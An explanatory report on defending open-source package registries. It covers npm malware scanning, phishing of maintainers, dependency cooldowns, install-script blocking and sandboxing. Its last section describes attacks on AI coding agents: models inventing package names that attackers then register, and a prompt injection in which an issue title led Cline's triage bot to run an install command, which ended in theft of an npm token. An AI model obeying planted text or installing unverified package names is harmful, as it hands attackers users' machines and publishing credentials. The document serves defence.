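In *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (28 July 2026), GitHub announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. After the scan, npm publishes the package, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. The scan typically takes about five minutes but can take 15 or more. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

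Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing security, resemble malware. GitHub now requires their maintainers to declare this and include a file explaining what the package is for. Later versions can't drop the declaration. OpenSourceMalware objects that honest security researchers will do this extra work while attackers ignore the rule. The rule could still help reviewers deal with false alarms, but a declaration isn't evidence that a package is safe.

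OpenSourceMalware supports scanning before release but doubts that npm's scanner will catch sophisticated attacks. GitHub had said in April that it already scanned every npm package, so the new system may be the same scanner run at an earlier stage. If so, function-flag had presumably already got past it. OpenSourceMalware also argues that a five-minute scan leaves no time for a person to confirm each detection. npm can reduce this problem by holding suspicious packages for longer while it releases the rest.

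Malicious code is harder to detect when it isn't in the package itself. The function-flag package downloaded its malware from another server, so a scan of the package could find only the code that fetched it. Dependency confusion is also difficult to detect, because npm has no access to the package names on a company's private registry.

GitHub has not published figures for how much malware the new system blocks or how often it makes mistakes. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages that worked on Windows, Mac and Linux. The malware started when programmers followed the instructions to load the package, rather than through an install script. GitHub's announcement didn't give a start date for the scans, so it's unclear whether these packages got past them or came before them.

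### What two-factor login prevents

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, often a six-digit code from a phone. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required people to turn it on before publishing. This should stop an attacker who has only guessed or bought a password, but figures for how many takeovers it has prevented are hard to find.

A fall in malware on PyPI is not good evidence that the two-factor login rule worked. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites counts by the security company ReversingLabs, which found 1,575 cases on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025. The rule was already in force throughout 2024, so it applied during both counts. Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, and two-factor login doesn't stop attackers from publishing through their own accounts.

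The rule doesn't stop attackers from using stolen publishing tokens either, because an automated build must be able to use its token without a person entering a code. Attackers used a stolen token to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions more than two years after PyPI's rule took effect.

Phishing can defeat the codes themselves, as it did when an attacker took over Josh Junon's npm account in September 2025 and altered chalk, debug and other packages. Security Boulevard's *How One Phishing Email Compromised 18 npm Packages and Billions of Installs* (2025) describes how it worked:

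1. Junon received an email that appeared to come from npm. It told him to update his two-factor login within 48 hours and warned that npm would start locking accounts on 10 September.
2. He opened the link on his phone. It led to npmjs.help instead of npmjs.com, a difference that is easy to miss on a small screen.
3. He entered his username, password and current six-digit code on what looked like npm's login page.

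Anyone who has a code like this can use it until it expires, so the attacker could enter it on the real site. Junon later wrote that the email had looked "very legitimate" and that his week had been stressful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*.

A hardware security key would have prevented this. The key's response is tied to the address of the website that requests it, so a response given to npmjs.help doesn't work on npmjs.com. npm didn't require a login method with this protection at the time. PyPI reported that more than 52% of its active users had one by the end of 2025. It asks people who still use codes to confirm their logins by email. A hardware key offers limited protection if the attacker controls the maintainer's computer, as in the axios attack.

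npm has since added protections for accounts that attackers do get into. GitHub says that since June 2026, npm has stopped its most influential accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code. Junon lost access to his account during the attack. If the attacker had to change the email address to lock him out, this rule would have given him three days to recover the account before the attacker could publish anything.

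Since May 2026, maintainers have also been able to hold each release until somebody approves it with two-factor login. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, in which malware published the packages without any maintainer's involvement. But the setting is optional, and a maintainer who approves releases out of habit could still let a malicious one through.

### Review before release or removal afterwards

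Linux distributions and app stores go further than a scan. Debian's developers choose which software to include, and Apple reviews iPhone apps before they appear in its store. The approaches compare roughly as follows:

| Approach | What it catches well | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People select or review software first | Misspelt names and obvious malware from strangers | Hidden code in software the reviewers trust | Reviewers' time and slower releases |
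| An automatic scan before release | Known malware and simple password theft | Disguised code and malware fetched later | False alarms that delay honest publishers |
| Removal after a report | Malware that users or researchers notice | Malware that nobody reports | Harm to the first people who install it |

Selection keeps out most of the malware found in public registries, because a stranger can't simply upload a package to Debian. It's less effective against an attacker whom the reviewers trust, such as the maintainer who put the backdoor in xz. App review has similar limits. In 2015, Apple's review passed a version of WeChat containing malicious code, which the developers had included unintentionally by using a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools.

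A public registry would struggle to pay for human review. Spending ten minutes on each of npm's 30,000 daily packages would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 full-time reviewers working every day of the year. Reviewing only PyPI's 700–800 new projects a day would take about 16 people, but would miss malicious updates to existing packages such as LiteLLM.

A long wait for human review would also hold up security fixes, whereas a scan usually delays them by only a few minutes.

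## Does waiting before installing help?

Waiting a week before installing new releases would have protected people from most of the recent attacks on popular packages, because somebody usually found the malicious version within hours or days. Waiting has little downside, and some tools now do it by default. But it doesn't help against malware that stays hidden for months, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works once many people wait.

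### How a cooldown works

A cooldown is a rule on the installer's side that refuses package versions younger than a set age. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, introduced a seven-day cooldown. In its invented example, a project uses version 1.80.2 of LiteLLM and accepts any later version below 2. Version 1.80.6 has been out for three weeks, and a malicious version, 1.80.8, came out yesterday. Updating the lockfile would normally bring in 1.80.8, but the cooldown makes the installer pick 1.80.6 instead. By the time 1.80.8 is a week old, the registry will probably have removed it.

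The installer applies a cooldown when it chooses versions, so the cooldown has no effect when someone installs from an existing lockfile. The installer also needs each version's upload time, which some registries don't provide. Schneider warns that, for this reason, pip's cooldown silently does nothing with some mirrors. npm stops with an error if no version is old enough.

Semgrep lets its developers make exceptions. It exempted its own internal packages because they were unlikely to contain malware and colleagues needed them straight away. It was already using a version of one outside package that was less than a week old, so it gave that package a fixed cut-off date, which allowed that version but blocked anything newer.

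### How long attacks last

William Woodruff, who created the security checker zizmor, argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post, which Brockmeier (2026) summarises in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight were discovered less than a week after they began, not counting the time the attacker spent preparing. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, quotes his conclusion that waiting 14 days would have prevented all but one of the ten. The exception was xz, which took five weeks to discover.

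*Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026), a talk by a Semgrep engineer, gives approximate durations for ten attacks, four of which (xz, tj-actions, Nx and chalk) were also in Woodruff's sample. The last column shows the result of applying a seven-day cooldown to each of the ten.

| Attack | Year | Duration | Would seven days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 2026 | 30 minutes | Yes |
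| LiteLLM | 2026 | 40 minutes | Yes |
| chalk and debug | 2025 | 2 hours | Yes |
| axios | 2026 | 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx | 2025 | 4 hours | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, first wave | 2025 | 1 day | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, second wave | 2025 | 3 days | Yes |
| tj-actions | 2025 | 1 day | Not for most users |
| xz | 2024 | 5 weeks | No |
| polyfill.io | 2024 | 4 months | No |

The LiteLLM figure is the project's low estimate, and the TanStack figure runs only until the first report, but neither error matters to someone who waits a week. Five of the seven attacks that a cooldown would have stopped lasted four hours or less, so waiting even one day would have provided most of the benefit.

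A short attack can still get past a cooldown if it doesn't involve a new version. In the attack on tj-actions, a component that projects use in GitHub's automated builds, the attacker moved existing version labels to malicious code. Projects that referred to the component by one of those labels got the malicious code without updating anything. Schneider describes the same method in the March 2026 attack on Trivy and in a June attack on another build component, codfish/semantic-release-action, where the attacker moved 23 labels. Projects can defend against this by referring to the exact code by its hash. Websites loaded the polyfill.io script directly from a server, so, as with a script piped from the web into a shell, there was no release for an installer to hold back.

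Woodruff's "80-90% reduction in exposure" is a reasonable description of his sample but a poor forecast for malware in general. Even if he had chosen his ten cases at random, eight out of ten would be statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. His sample also consisted of prominent attacks, which people tend to discover quickly because they affect popular packages. A cooldown of a week or two would not have stopped function-flag, which was on npm for more than two years, or the malicious dependency of event-stream, which was available for 52 days.

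A larger review, GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. These were also well-known attacks, so the review probably has the same bias.

Many organisations install releases soon enough to be at risk. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. It calculates that waiting 12 hours would have been enough to avoid the compromised releases of both axios and Nx, though it recommends waiting a week.

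### From an optional setting to a default

According to Tanaka and colleagues, the update bot Renovate has offered a delay since 2019, originally because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break the builds of projects that had already adopted it. In 2025, security became the main reason for the delay. The dates below come from Tanaka and colleagues for Dependabot, from Datadog for pnpm and Yarn, and from Willison (2026) for the rest.

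| Date | Tool | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dependabot | Optional cooldown for proposed updates |
| September 2025 | pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | Optional minimum age |
| October 2025 | Bun (JavaScript) | Optional minimum age |
| December 2025 | uv (Python) | Ages such as "1 week", where it had accepted only fixed dates |
| January 2026 | pip (Python) | Optional cut-off date, with relative ages added in April |
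| February 2026 | npm (JavaScript) | Optional minimum age |

Some tools have since made waiting the default. pnpm 11 ignores versions less than 24 hours old unless the user changes the setting. In April 2026 Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, began waiting a day before using new npm and PyPI releases in the software it distributes. Schneider argues that such a short wait is enough for Homebrew because a person also reviews each update.

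On 14 July, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing a routine update. GitHub chose three days so that most malicious releases would be taken offline before Dependabot proposed them, without delaying updates longer than necessary. The wait doesn't protect a programmer who runs `npm install`, because it applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, and npm's own cooldown is off by default.

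### Who chose to wait

Before that change, few projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown. From July 2025 to April 2026, Tanaka and colleagues followed 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted a cooldown during the study, and none gave it up completely. Three removed it temporarily while they investigated why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates.

A project can set a different delay for each package ecosystem it uses. The researchers found 244 general delays, ranging from 2 to 42 days, and 157 of these (64.3%) were seven days. Hardly anyone used the more detailed options, such as a longer wait for major releases.

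Of the 92 adoptions with a clear reason, 83 were at least partly for security. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. By default zizmor now warns about delays shorter than seven days, which may partly explain why seven days is popular. That popularity isn't evidence that seven days is the best choice.

The adopters were also busier projects, with a median of 360 contributors and 54 Dependabot proposals, compared with 179 and 19 for the others. An optional setting may therefore help small projects least, which is a good argument for turning it on by default. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, and the axios attack at the end of March may have prompted some of it.

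### Does waiting depend on other people getting hacked?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait benefit from the suffering of those who don't. The people who install first serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and may not know that cooldowns exist. Others responded to Woodruff's post by worrying that if everybody waited a week, they would all discover the malware a week later.

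Woodruff replied to *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* on Lobsters, a forum for programmers. He accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding, but said that people who wait rely on security companies rather than on victims. These companies scan new releases and have a financial reason to find malware quickly, since each discovery brings them publicity. He cited the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM as examples that scanning had caught.

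axios is a better example, because a scanner flagged it within minutes. LiteLLM fits Paterson's argument more closely, because users raised the alarm, as they did with Nx and xz. Scanners can find much of this malware without a victim, but some attacks would probably have lasted longer if nobody had installed the release.

Paterson answered that if scanners can catch attacks, there is no need to let anyone install a release before scanning finishes. He objected most to companies waiting two weeks while individuals took the risk. Another participant pointed out that people who wait may also help those who don't, because an attack that reaches fewer machines is less profitable.

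Scanning companies may also pay less attention to obscure packages, where a discovery brings less publicity. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad raises this doubt and suggests spreading the risk by having different projects adopt each release at different times. Woodruff objected that a project could then no longer choose one clear waiting period, and that its exposure would vary from package to package.

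### Could attackers wait too?

The attacks in Woodruff's sample took place when most people updated quickly, so, insanitybit argues, they can't show how attackers would behave if most people waited. One participant in a discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* described a likely response, malware that checks the date and does nothing until the usual cooldown has passed. A scanner could run the package with a false clock, but the malware could then get the time from the internet.

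Woodruff conceded that his figures might not hold in the future. He still expected cooldowns to work fairly well, because attackers already want to stay hidden and must choose between popular packages, which offer more victims but attract more scrutiny, and obscure ones, which give them more time but fewer victims. He said that even half the effect he had measured would be very good for something so easy to adopt.

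Delaying the malware is also risky for an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account, because the maintainer may notice the unauthorised release during the wait even if its code does nothing suspicious. This doesn't help if the maintainer is the attacker, as with xz.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* correctly objects that a package isn't safe just because it is 30 days old, but a cooldown can still reduce the risk. Sonatype sells other protections against malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. insanitybit would rather put installations in a sandbox, which could limit the damage no matter when the malware ran.

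A comparison of attacks before and after waiting became common would settle whether it helps. It would need to show how long malicious releases went unnoticed, how many people installed them and whether attackers had begun to delay their malware. Such a comparison is hard to find. Dependabot has had a default cooldown for less than five months, and Tanaka and colleagues measured who used cooldowns but not whether those users avoided attacks. Schneider says that teams with cooldowns escaped the Nx attack but gives no figures.

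### Urgent fixes

Cooldowns can delay fixes as well as malware. A participant in the Lobsters discussion gave the example of OpenSSL 1.0.1g, which fixed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. If an operator had waited a week to install it, their server would have been open to a publicly known attack.

Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately. The guide from RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, explains how to turn off the cooldown for a single installation. But Schneider warns that broad rules in Renovate can hold back security updates too, and recommends setting a deadline for critical fixes, such as 72 hours.

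An attacker who controls a package might also abuse the exception, insanitybit suggests, by reporting a flaw in an older version so that the malicious release looks like an urgent fix. Woodruff notes that a maintainer has to approve a security advisory on GitHub, which would stop an attacker who had only a publishing token but not one who had taken over the maintainer's account. A reader of Brockmeier's article adds that an advisory draws attention to the release, which an attacker may not want.

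Exceptions also miss unlabelled fixes. Hasan and colleagues found that many security fixes don't mention a vulnerability, so a bot may delay them as routine updates. For most projects, a few extra days is a short delay compared with the months that projects without an update bot often take. The delay is riskier for software that anyone on the internet can reach. Another of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that attackers can now use language models to work out quickly what a fix changed and how to exploit the older version.

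### Upload queues

Paterson would put the delay in the registry instead, using an upload queue that holds a new version before serving it to the public. During the wait, security companies could scan the release, volunteers could test it and anyone could see what had changed. The registry could also notify all the package's maintainers, which might alert them to a stolen account.

An upload queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also cover installations that bypass a project's settings. Someone whose project has a cooldown can still run `pip install litellm` outside that project and get the newest version.

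Paterson cites Debian as a precedent, where a new package normally waits 2 to 10 days before it reaches "testing". The comparison isn't exact, because the package first goes into "unstable", which people can install from immediately. Debian still has early users, but they have chosen to take that risk. The wait did not keep the xz backdoor out of testing.

Woodruff agreed that an upload queue was the better design but thought it would be much harder to introduce. Registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, and PyPI has few people to make those decisions. Paterson replied that Debian had managed for decades on a small budget, and suggested charging companies for faster reviews. But Debian accepts uploads from a limited group of trusted people, whereas anyone can publish to PyPI.

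A queue would also slow down honest authors. If someone maintained four packages, each depending on the one before, a three-day queue could delay a single change by 12 days. Letting people request a queued version by name would solve this, but impatient users could then skip the queue too.

PyPI had announced no plans for an upload queue when Brockmeier wrote in April. npm's scan before release acts as a very short queue, but a delay of a few minutes gives a maintainer little chance to notice a release that somebody else made.

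## Does limiting what installed code can do help?

Limiting what code can do helps even when nobody has recognised the code as malicious. A program without network access can't send out stolen passwords, no matter who wrote or signed it, whereas scanners and waiting periods only help if someone or something notices the problem first. But the limit has to apply whenever the code runs. Most known npm malware used install scripts, which npm now blocks by default. Within days of that change, an attacker got past the block by moving the same malware into code that runs later. Broader limits are harder to adopt because they break some builds and many legitimate programs need the access that malware uses.

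### ActiveX and Java applets

In the late 1990s, web pages could include two kinds of small program that handled trust in opposite ways. An ActiveX control was an ordinary Windows program. Internet Explorer checked its signature, showed the visitor the signer's name and asked whether to install the control. If the visitor agreed, it could do anything the visitor could. A Java applet ran without a prompt, but in a sandbox that stopped it from reading or changing files on the visitor's computer or connecting to any server except the one it had come from.

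In 1996 a programmer called Fred McLain published Exploder, an ActiveX control that shut down the visitor's PC. He had signed it with a genuine certificate, so the signature check worked correctly but gave no protection. Controls from reputable companies were also a risk. Other web pages could often use a control once it was installed, so a bug in it could give any website full rights over the machine. Microsoft eventually distributed lists of controls that Internet Explorer should refuse to load.

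Java's main problem was bugs in the sandbox. Researchers at Princeton showed in 1996 that an applet could escape it and run arbitrary code, and people kept finding similar flaws for more than 15 years. In 2012 the Flashback malware used one to infect about 600,000 Macs. The sandbox was also too strict for some useful programs, since an applet couldn't save a document. From 1997 signed applets could get more access, so users again had to decide whether to trust a program's publisher, as they did with ActiveX.

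Applets still had the better design. A malicious applet had to exploit a flaw, which Java's developers could fix, while a malicious ActiveX control could do harm once a visitor clicked "Yes". Browsers have since dropped both, but they run JavaScript from unfamiliar websites in a sandbox without asking the user for permission.

### Why install scripts suited attackers

For most of its history, npm treated packages much as Internet Explorer treated ActiveX controls, but without asking the user's permission. Install scripts ran automatically on build servers as well as programmers' own machines. They ran even for packages that the finished program never used, so the axios attacker could add a malicious dependency and leave axios's own code almost unchanged.

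*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) counted install scripts across the registry in June 2021. Guo and colleagues counted them in their more recent malware collection.

| Packages examined | Share with an install script | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.49 million npm packages | 2.2% | Zahan and colleagues |
| 14,892 popular npm packages | 2.4% | Zahan and colleagues |
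| 3,635 known malicious packages | 93.9% | Zahan and colleagues |
| 6,420 known malicious versions | 81.6% | Guo and colleagues |

Few packages need install scripts and most known malware had them, which is a strong argument for turning them off. That doesn't mean turning them off would stop 80–90% of attacks, because the counts include only malware that somebody found, and scanners check install scripts closely. In the test by Guo and colleagues, two of the 22 rules in the scanner GuardDog produced over 90% of its detections, and one of those two was for install scripts. Attackers also used install scripts because they worked, and could turn to other methods if the scripts were blocked.

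Ruby's registry gives a hint of what happens without install scripts. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined malicious packages from several registries and found that 56% acted during installation and 43% when the program ran. RubyGems had no equivalent of npm's install scripts, and all the malicious Ruby packages in the collection acted when the program ran.

### What pnpm and npm changed

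pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in version 10, which Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, reported in January 2025. Developers could list the packages whose scripts they wanted to run. pnpm (2025) later let them approve a single version, so that approving today's release doesn't approve tomorrow's. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.26*, describes another change in the same release, which stopped packages fetched from Git repositories from running preparation scripts without permission.

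npm followed in July 2026. GitHub (2026) explains that npm 12 also blocks two less obvious routes:

- npm used to compile any package that contained a file called binding.gyp, even if the package listed no install script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers had already used this to get past scanners that checked only the listed scripts.
- A package could tell npm to fetch a dependency from a Git repository or web address instead of the registry. The malicious TanStack packages did this, and npm 12 would have refused to fetch the extra dependency unless the user had allowed it.

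The project's own scripts still run. If npm skips a dependency's script, it prints a warning and finishes the installation. Developers can then approve or deny each package, and npm saves their decisions in package.json for the rest of the team. A stricter setting makes the installation fail instead, which suits build servers, where nobody may be reading the warnings.

The new default would have kept the Nx and axios malware from running during installation. It would not have stopped the malicious code in event-stream or in the altered versions of chalk and debug, because that code ran as part of the program.

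### jscrambler, July 2026

jscrambler is an npm package that makes a website's JavaScript harder to copy or tamper with. On 11 July, the same week that npm 12 came out, an attacker with a stolen publishing credential released five malicious versions. SafeDep's *Official jscrambler npm Package Compromised Across Multiple Releases* (2026) gives the timeline, in UTC:

| Time | Version | When the malware ran |
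|---|---|---|
| 15:12 | 8.14.0 | During installation |
| 17:07 | 8.15.0 | Clean version from the company |
| 17:26 | 8.16.0 | During installation |
| 17:41 | 8.17.0 | During installation |
| 17:46 | 8.18.0 | When a program loaded the package or someone ran it |
| 17:53 | 8.20.0 | When a program loaded the package or someone ran it |
| 18:12 | 8.22.0 | Clean version from the company |

Version 8.17.0 also contained a setting called `allowScripts` that named jscrambler itself. SafeDep describes this as an attempt to get past pnpm, but npm 12 uses the same name for its list of approved packages. npm reads that list from the project being built, not from its dependencies, so the setting presumably had no effect. Five minutes later, the attacker removed the install script and put the same malware at the top of the package's main files. Socket's *jscrambler npm Package Compromised in Supply Chain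 Attack* (2026) confirms that the malware was identical in all five versions.

Someone who always installed the newest version was at risk for 161 minutes with an older npm and its default settings. With npm 12, they were at risk for 26 minutes if they had not already approved jscrambler. During those 26 minutes, the malware ran only if they used the package, but people who install a build tool generally do use it.

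Jscrambler's *Security Advisory* (2026) gives a total of 1,479 downloads but doesn't break them down by npm version, so it's unclear how many victims an upgrade would have protected. Most were probably still on an older npm, since version 12 had been out for only a few days. npm normally comes with Node.js, and many people get a new npm only when they upgrade Node.js. Gooding reported in July that npm's developers hoped to add version 12 to Node.js 24 and 26 so that people wouldn't have to wait for Node.js 27.

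Blocking install scripts still makes an attack harder. Malware then can't run until a program loads the package, which may never happen, and any delay gives scanners time to flag it. Socket flagged the first malicious version after six minutes. But once a program loads the package, the malware has the same rights it would have had during installation.

### Builds without a network or keys

A sandbox around the whole build covers install scripts and everything that runs after them. Usually, the build system first downloads the source code and dependencies and checks their hashes, then cuts off the network and runs the build in an environment that contains only those files. Nix builds most packages this way on Linux, and Debian's policy forbids packages from using the network while they build.

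Limiting what a build script can do protects the machine running the build, but not necessarily the people who use the result. The xz backdoor got into the compression library without needing a network connection. It changed the library during the build, which a build script has to be able to do.

Keeping credentials away from code that doesn't need them is often easier. The altered Codecov script sent out every environment variable on its customers' build servers, but a tool that measures how much of a program its tests run doesn't need cloud passwords. LiteLLM's publishing token leaked through a security scanner, which didn't need it. In both cases, the same malicious code could have run and found much less to steal if those credentials had been kept from it.

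Keeping a secret from installed code only helps if the code can't reach it another way. On GitHub, a project can give a secret to one step of a job and not the others, but the steps share a machine. The malware that attacked TanStack found the project's publishing token by searching that machine's memory. It's safer to build the package in one job that has no permission to publish, then pass the finished file to a second job that publishes it and runs no outside code. A compromised build could still put malware in the file, but it couldn't take the token and use it to publish anything else.

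Secrets are harder to remove from programmers' own machines. Socket found that the jscrambler malware looked for cloud credentials, browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI coding tools, which often contain keys. If programmers work in a container that can access only the project's folder, malware inside it can't reach most of these. If the project needs a key for an online service, a separate program outside the container can hold the key and add it to approved requests. Malware in the container could still misuse the service while the malware was running, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later.

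### Permissions while a program runs

Deno, an alternative to Node.js, denies a program access to files, the network and environment variables unless the user grants it. Someone with a program that emails invoices could start it like this:

`deno run --allow-read=./invoices --allow-net=mail.example.com send.ts`

A malicious package inside that program could not read the user's private keys or contact the attacker's server. It could still read the invoices and might email them to the attacker, because the program has permission to do both.

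Deno's permissions apply to the whole program, so a package that formats dates gets the same access as one that sends email. Permission to start other programs is especially risky, because those programs run outside Deno's sandbox. Users can grant every permission with a single option, `-A`. Node.js now has a permission system too, but its documentation warns that malicious code can get around it and describes it as protection against accidents.

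LavaMoat, a tool from the team behind the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, limits what each package can do. It detects which features a package uses, such as network access, and lists them in a policy that developers can review. If a new version of a package that colours text tries to contact a server, LavaMoat blocks the attempt. This protection fails if developers update the policy to allow the connection without reading the changes.

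Browser extensions show the risk of granting broad permissions. Many extensions ask to read and change data on every website. If an update needs certain additional permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. But an attacker who takes over an extension that already has broad access may not need any more. In December 2024, attackers published a malicious version of the security company Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users, and used it to steal login data. They had persuaded an employee to approve a request, on Google's genuine permission page, that let their app publish extensions for the company.

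### Do people grant whatever they are asked for?

Most people grant most requests, but they refuse more often when a request appears at the moment the program tries to access something. Early versions of Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed another 25. In both groups only 17% paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

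Since 2015 Android has asked for sensitive permissions one at a time, while the app is running. In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they granted 84% of requests. Participants refused the microphone more often (23%) than the calendar (10%), and a common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the access. So they did distinguish between requests to some extent, though they knew they were in a study.

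A high approval rate can be reasonable, because most requests come from honest apps. It matters more whether people refuse the bad ones, and these studies didn't test that with malware. A better design can also make the decision unnecessary. When an app opens the phone's own photo picker, it receives only the picture the user chooses, so the user doesn't have to decide whether to trust it with the whole collection.

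npm 12 asks a harder question than a phone does. Gooding points out that its list of pending approvals includes the command each script runs, but not which files the script reads or whether it uses the network. A developer who sees `node install.js` learns very little. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* warns that annoyed developers may approve everything, which takes one command, `npm approve-scripts --all`. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* also expects approval to become a reflex. Both are predictions, and figures for what developers have actually approved since July are hard to find.

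The number of decisions should be manageable at first. If 2.4% of packages have install scripts, as among popular packages in 2021, a project with the median 161 dependencies would have about four to approve, and a project with 871, including development tools, would have about 21. A developer could review four scripts properly, but many people faced with 21 would be tempted to approve them all. An approved package can also turn malicious later, and if it was approved once by name, its new install script could still run, as it could before npm 12.

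### What limits cost

Some packages stop working when npm skips their scripts. The image library sharp and the password library bcrypt may need to compile code for the user's machine, and Puppeteer, which controls a web browser, downloads one during installation. The failure can be confusing because npm finishes the installation normally and the program crashes later when it tries to load the missing part. Other scripts can be skipped without breaking anything, such as the one in core-js, which has about 40 million downloads a week. That script mainly prints an appeal for support.

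Package authors can avoid some of this trouble by publishing a ready-made version for each operating system and letting npm pick the right one, as the build tool esbuild does. But a programmer interviewed by ReversingLabs expects other authors to find ways around the restrictions, which would make legitimate packages look more like malware and make scanning harder.

A build without network access takes more work to set up, because somebody has to list in advance every file it needs. Projects whose tests contact a real database or website have to replace it with a local copy or make an exception. Malware can also use each exception, particularly if it allows access to a site where anyone can upload files. The Nx malware and Shai-Hulud both published stolen secrets on GitHub, which many builds have to contact.

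Some programs can't do their job without the access that would make them dangerous. A backup program has to read private files and send them somewhere, and a deployment tool needs both the network and the keys to a company's servers. A sandbox can restrict such a tool to one destination or give it a key that expires within an hour. An attacker who took over the deployment tool could still put malicious code on the company's servers during that hour.

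## What changes when an AI agent picks the package and writes the command?

A bad install command usually does as much harm when an agent runs it as when a person does, but using an agent changes where the command comes from and how closely anyone checks it. An agent can invent a package name, obey text an attacker planted, or follow a company's genuine instructions to install a package whose name a stranger has since registered. People approve most of the commands agents propose. But an agent can read every line of a package before installing it, which people hardly ever do.

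### Package names that models invent

A language model generates a package name the way it generates any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Unless it looks the name up, it may produce a plausible one that nobody has published. An attacker who learns of such a name can publish malware under it, an attack known as slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They took the package names from the install commands in each sample, asked the models which other packages the code needed, and checked all the names against lists of real packages. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% matched no real package. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial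 models and 21.7% for models that anyone could download.

An attacker needs an invented package name that a model will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore send ordinary requests to a popular model, note which invented names recur, and register those.

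These rates are out of date because they come from 2023 and 2024 models that answered without using any tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error from the registry and can look for the right name. But it gets no error in the case that matters most, when an attacker has already registered the name and the installation succeeds.

Comparable rates are hard to find for the leading models of 2026 working as agents. They are probably lower, but an invented name can spread even if no model invents it again. An agent skill is a downloadable folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Some skills included instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name looks like a blend of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other developers copied and modified the skills, and the name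 spread to 237 repositories.

Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher who noticed the second Shai-Hulud wave, registered react-codeshift on npm before an attacker could. According to an article on longform.social, he saw downloads immediately. They came through several installation programs, which suggested that people were using modified copies of the skills as well as the originals. Some downloads may have come from security scanners.

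Models also invent web addresses. Unit 42 calls registering them "phantom squatting" and gives the example of a coding assistant that invents an address for a company's benefits website. An invented address is as dangerous as an invented package name if the agent pipes a script from it into a shell.

### Text planted by an attacker

Prompt injection works because the program around a model combines the user's task, the developer's rules and the contents of any web page or file the model reads into one long text. The program can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions that come from outside sources. This training makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in the program prevents it from doing so.

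An attack on Cline, a coding agent that people install through npm, shows how such a sentence can lead to a malicious package. Cline's GitHub project used an AI bot to sort the problems that users reported. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, described how an attacker could exploit it:

1. The attacker reports a problem and puts an instruction to install a certain package in the title.
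2. The bot's program copies the title into the model's prompt. The model treats it as part of the task and runs the install command.
3. The package's install script puts altered files into a cache that the project's release workflow also uses, as happened at TanStack three months later.
4. The release workflow loads those files, which lets the attacker steal the project's npm token.

An account in LWN confirms that the attacker got the token through an instruction in a title. On 17 February 2026, somebody used the token to publish a version of Cline whose install script installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Superagent, a company that sells security for AI agents, says the npm package took eight hours to fix. Cline had repaired the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's public warning but had not revoked the exposed token.

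One LWN reader wondered why an attacker who could install anything had chosen OpenClaw, which isn't malware. The attacker may have chosen it because it runs in the background and stays on the machine after the user removes Cline. In any case, the bot didn't need to be able to run commands to sort reports.

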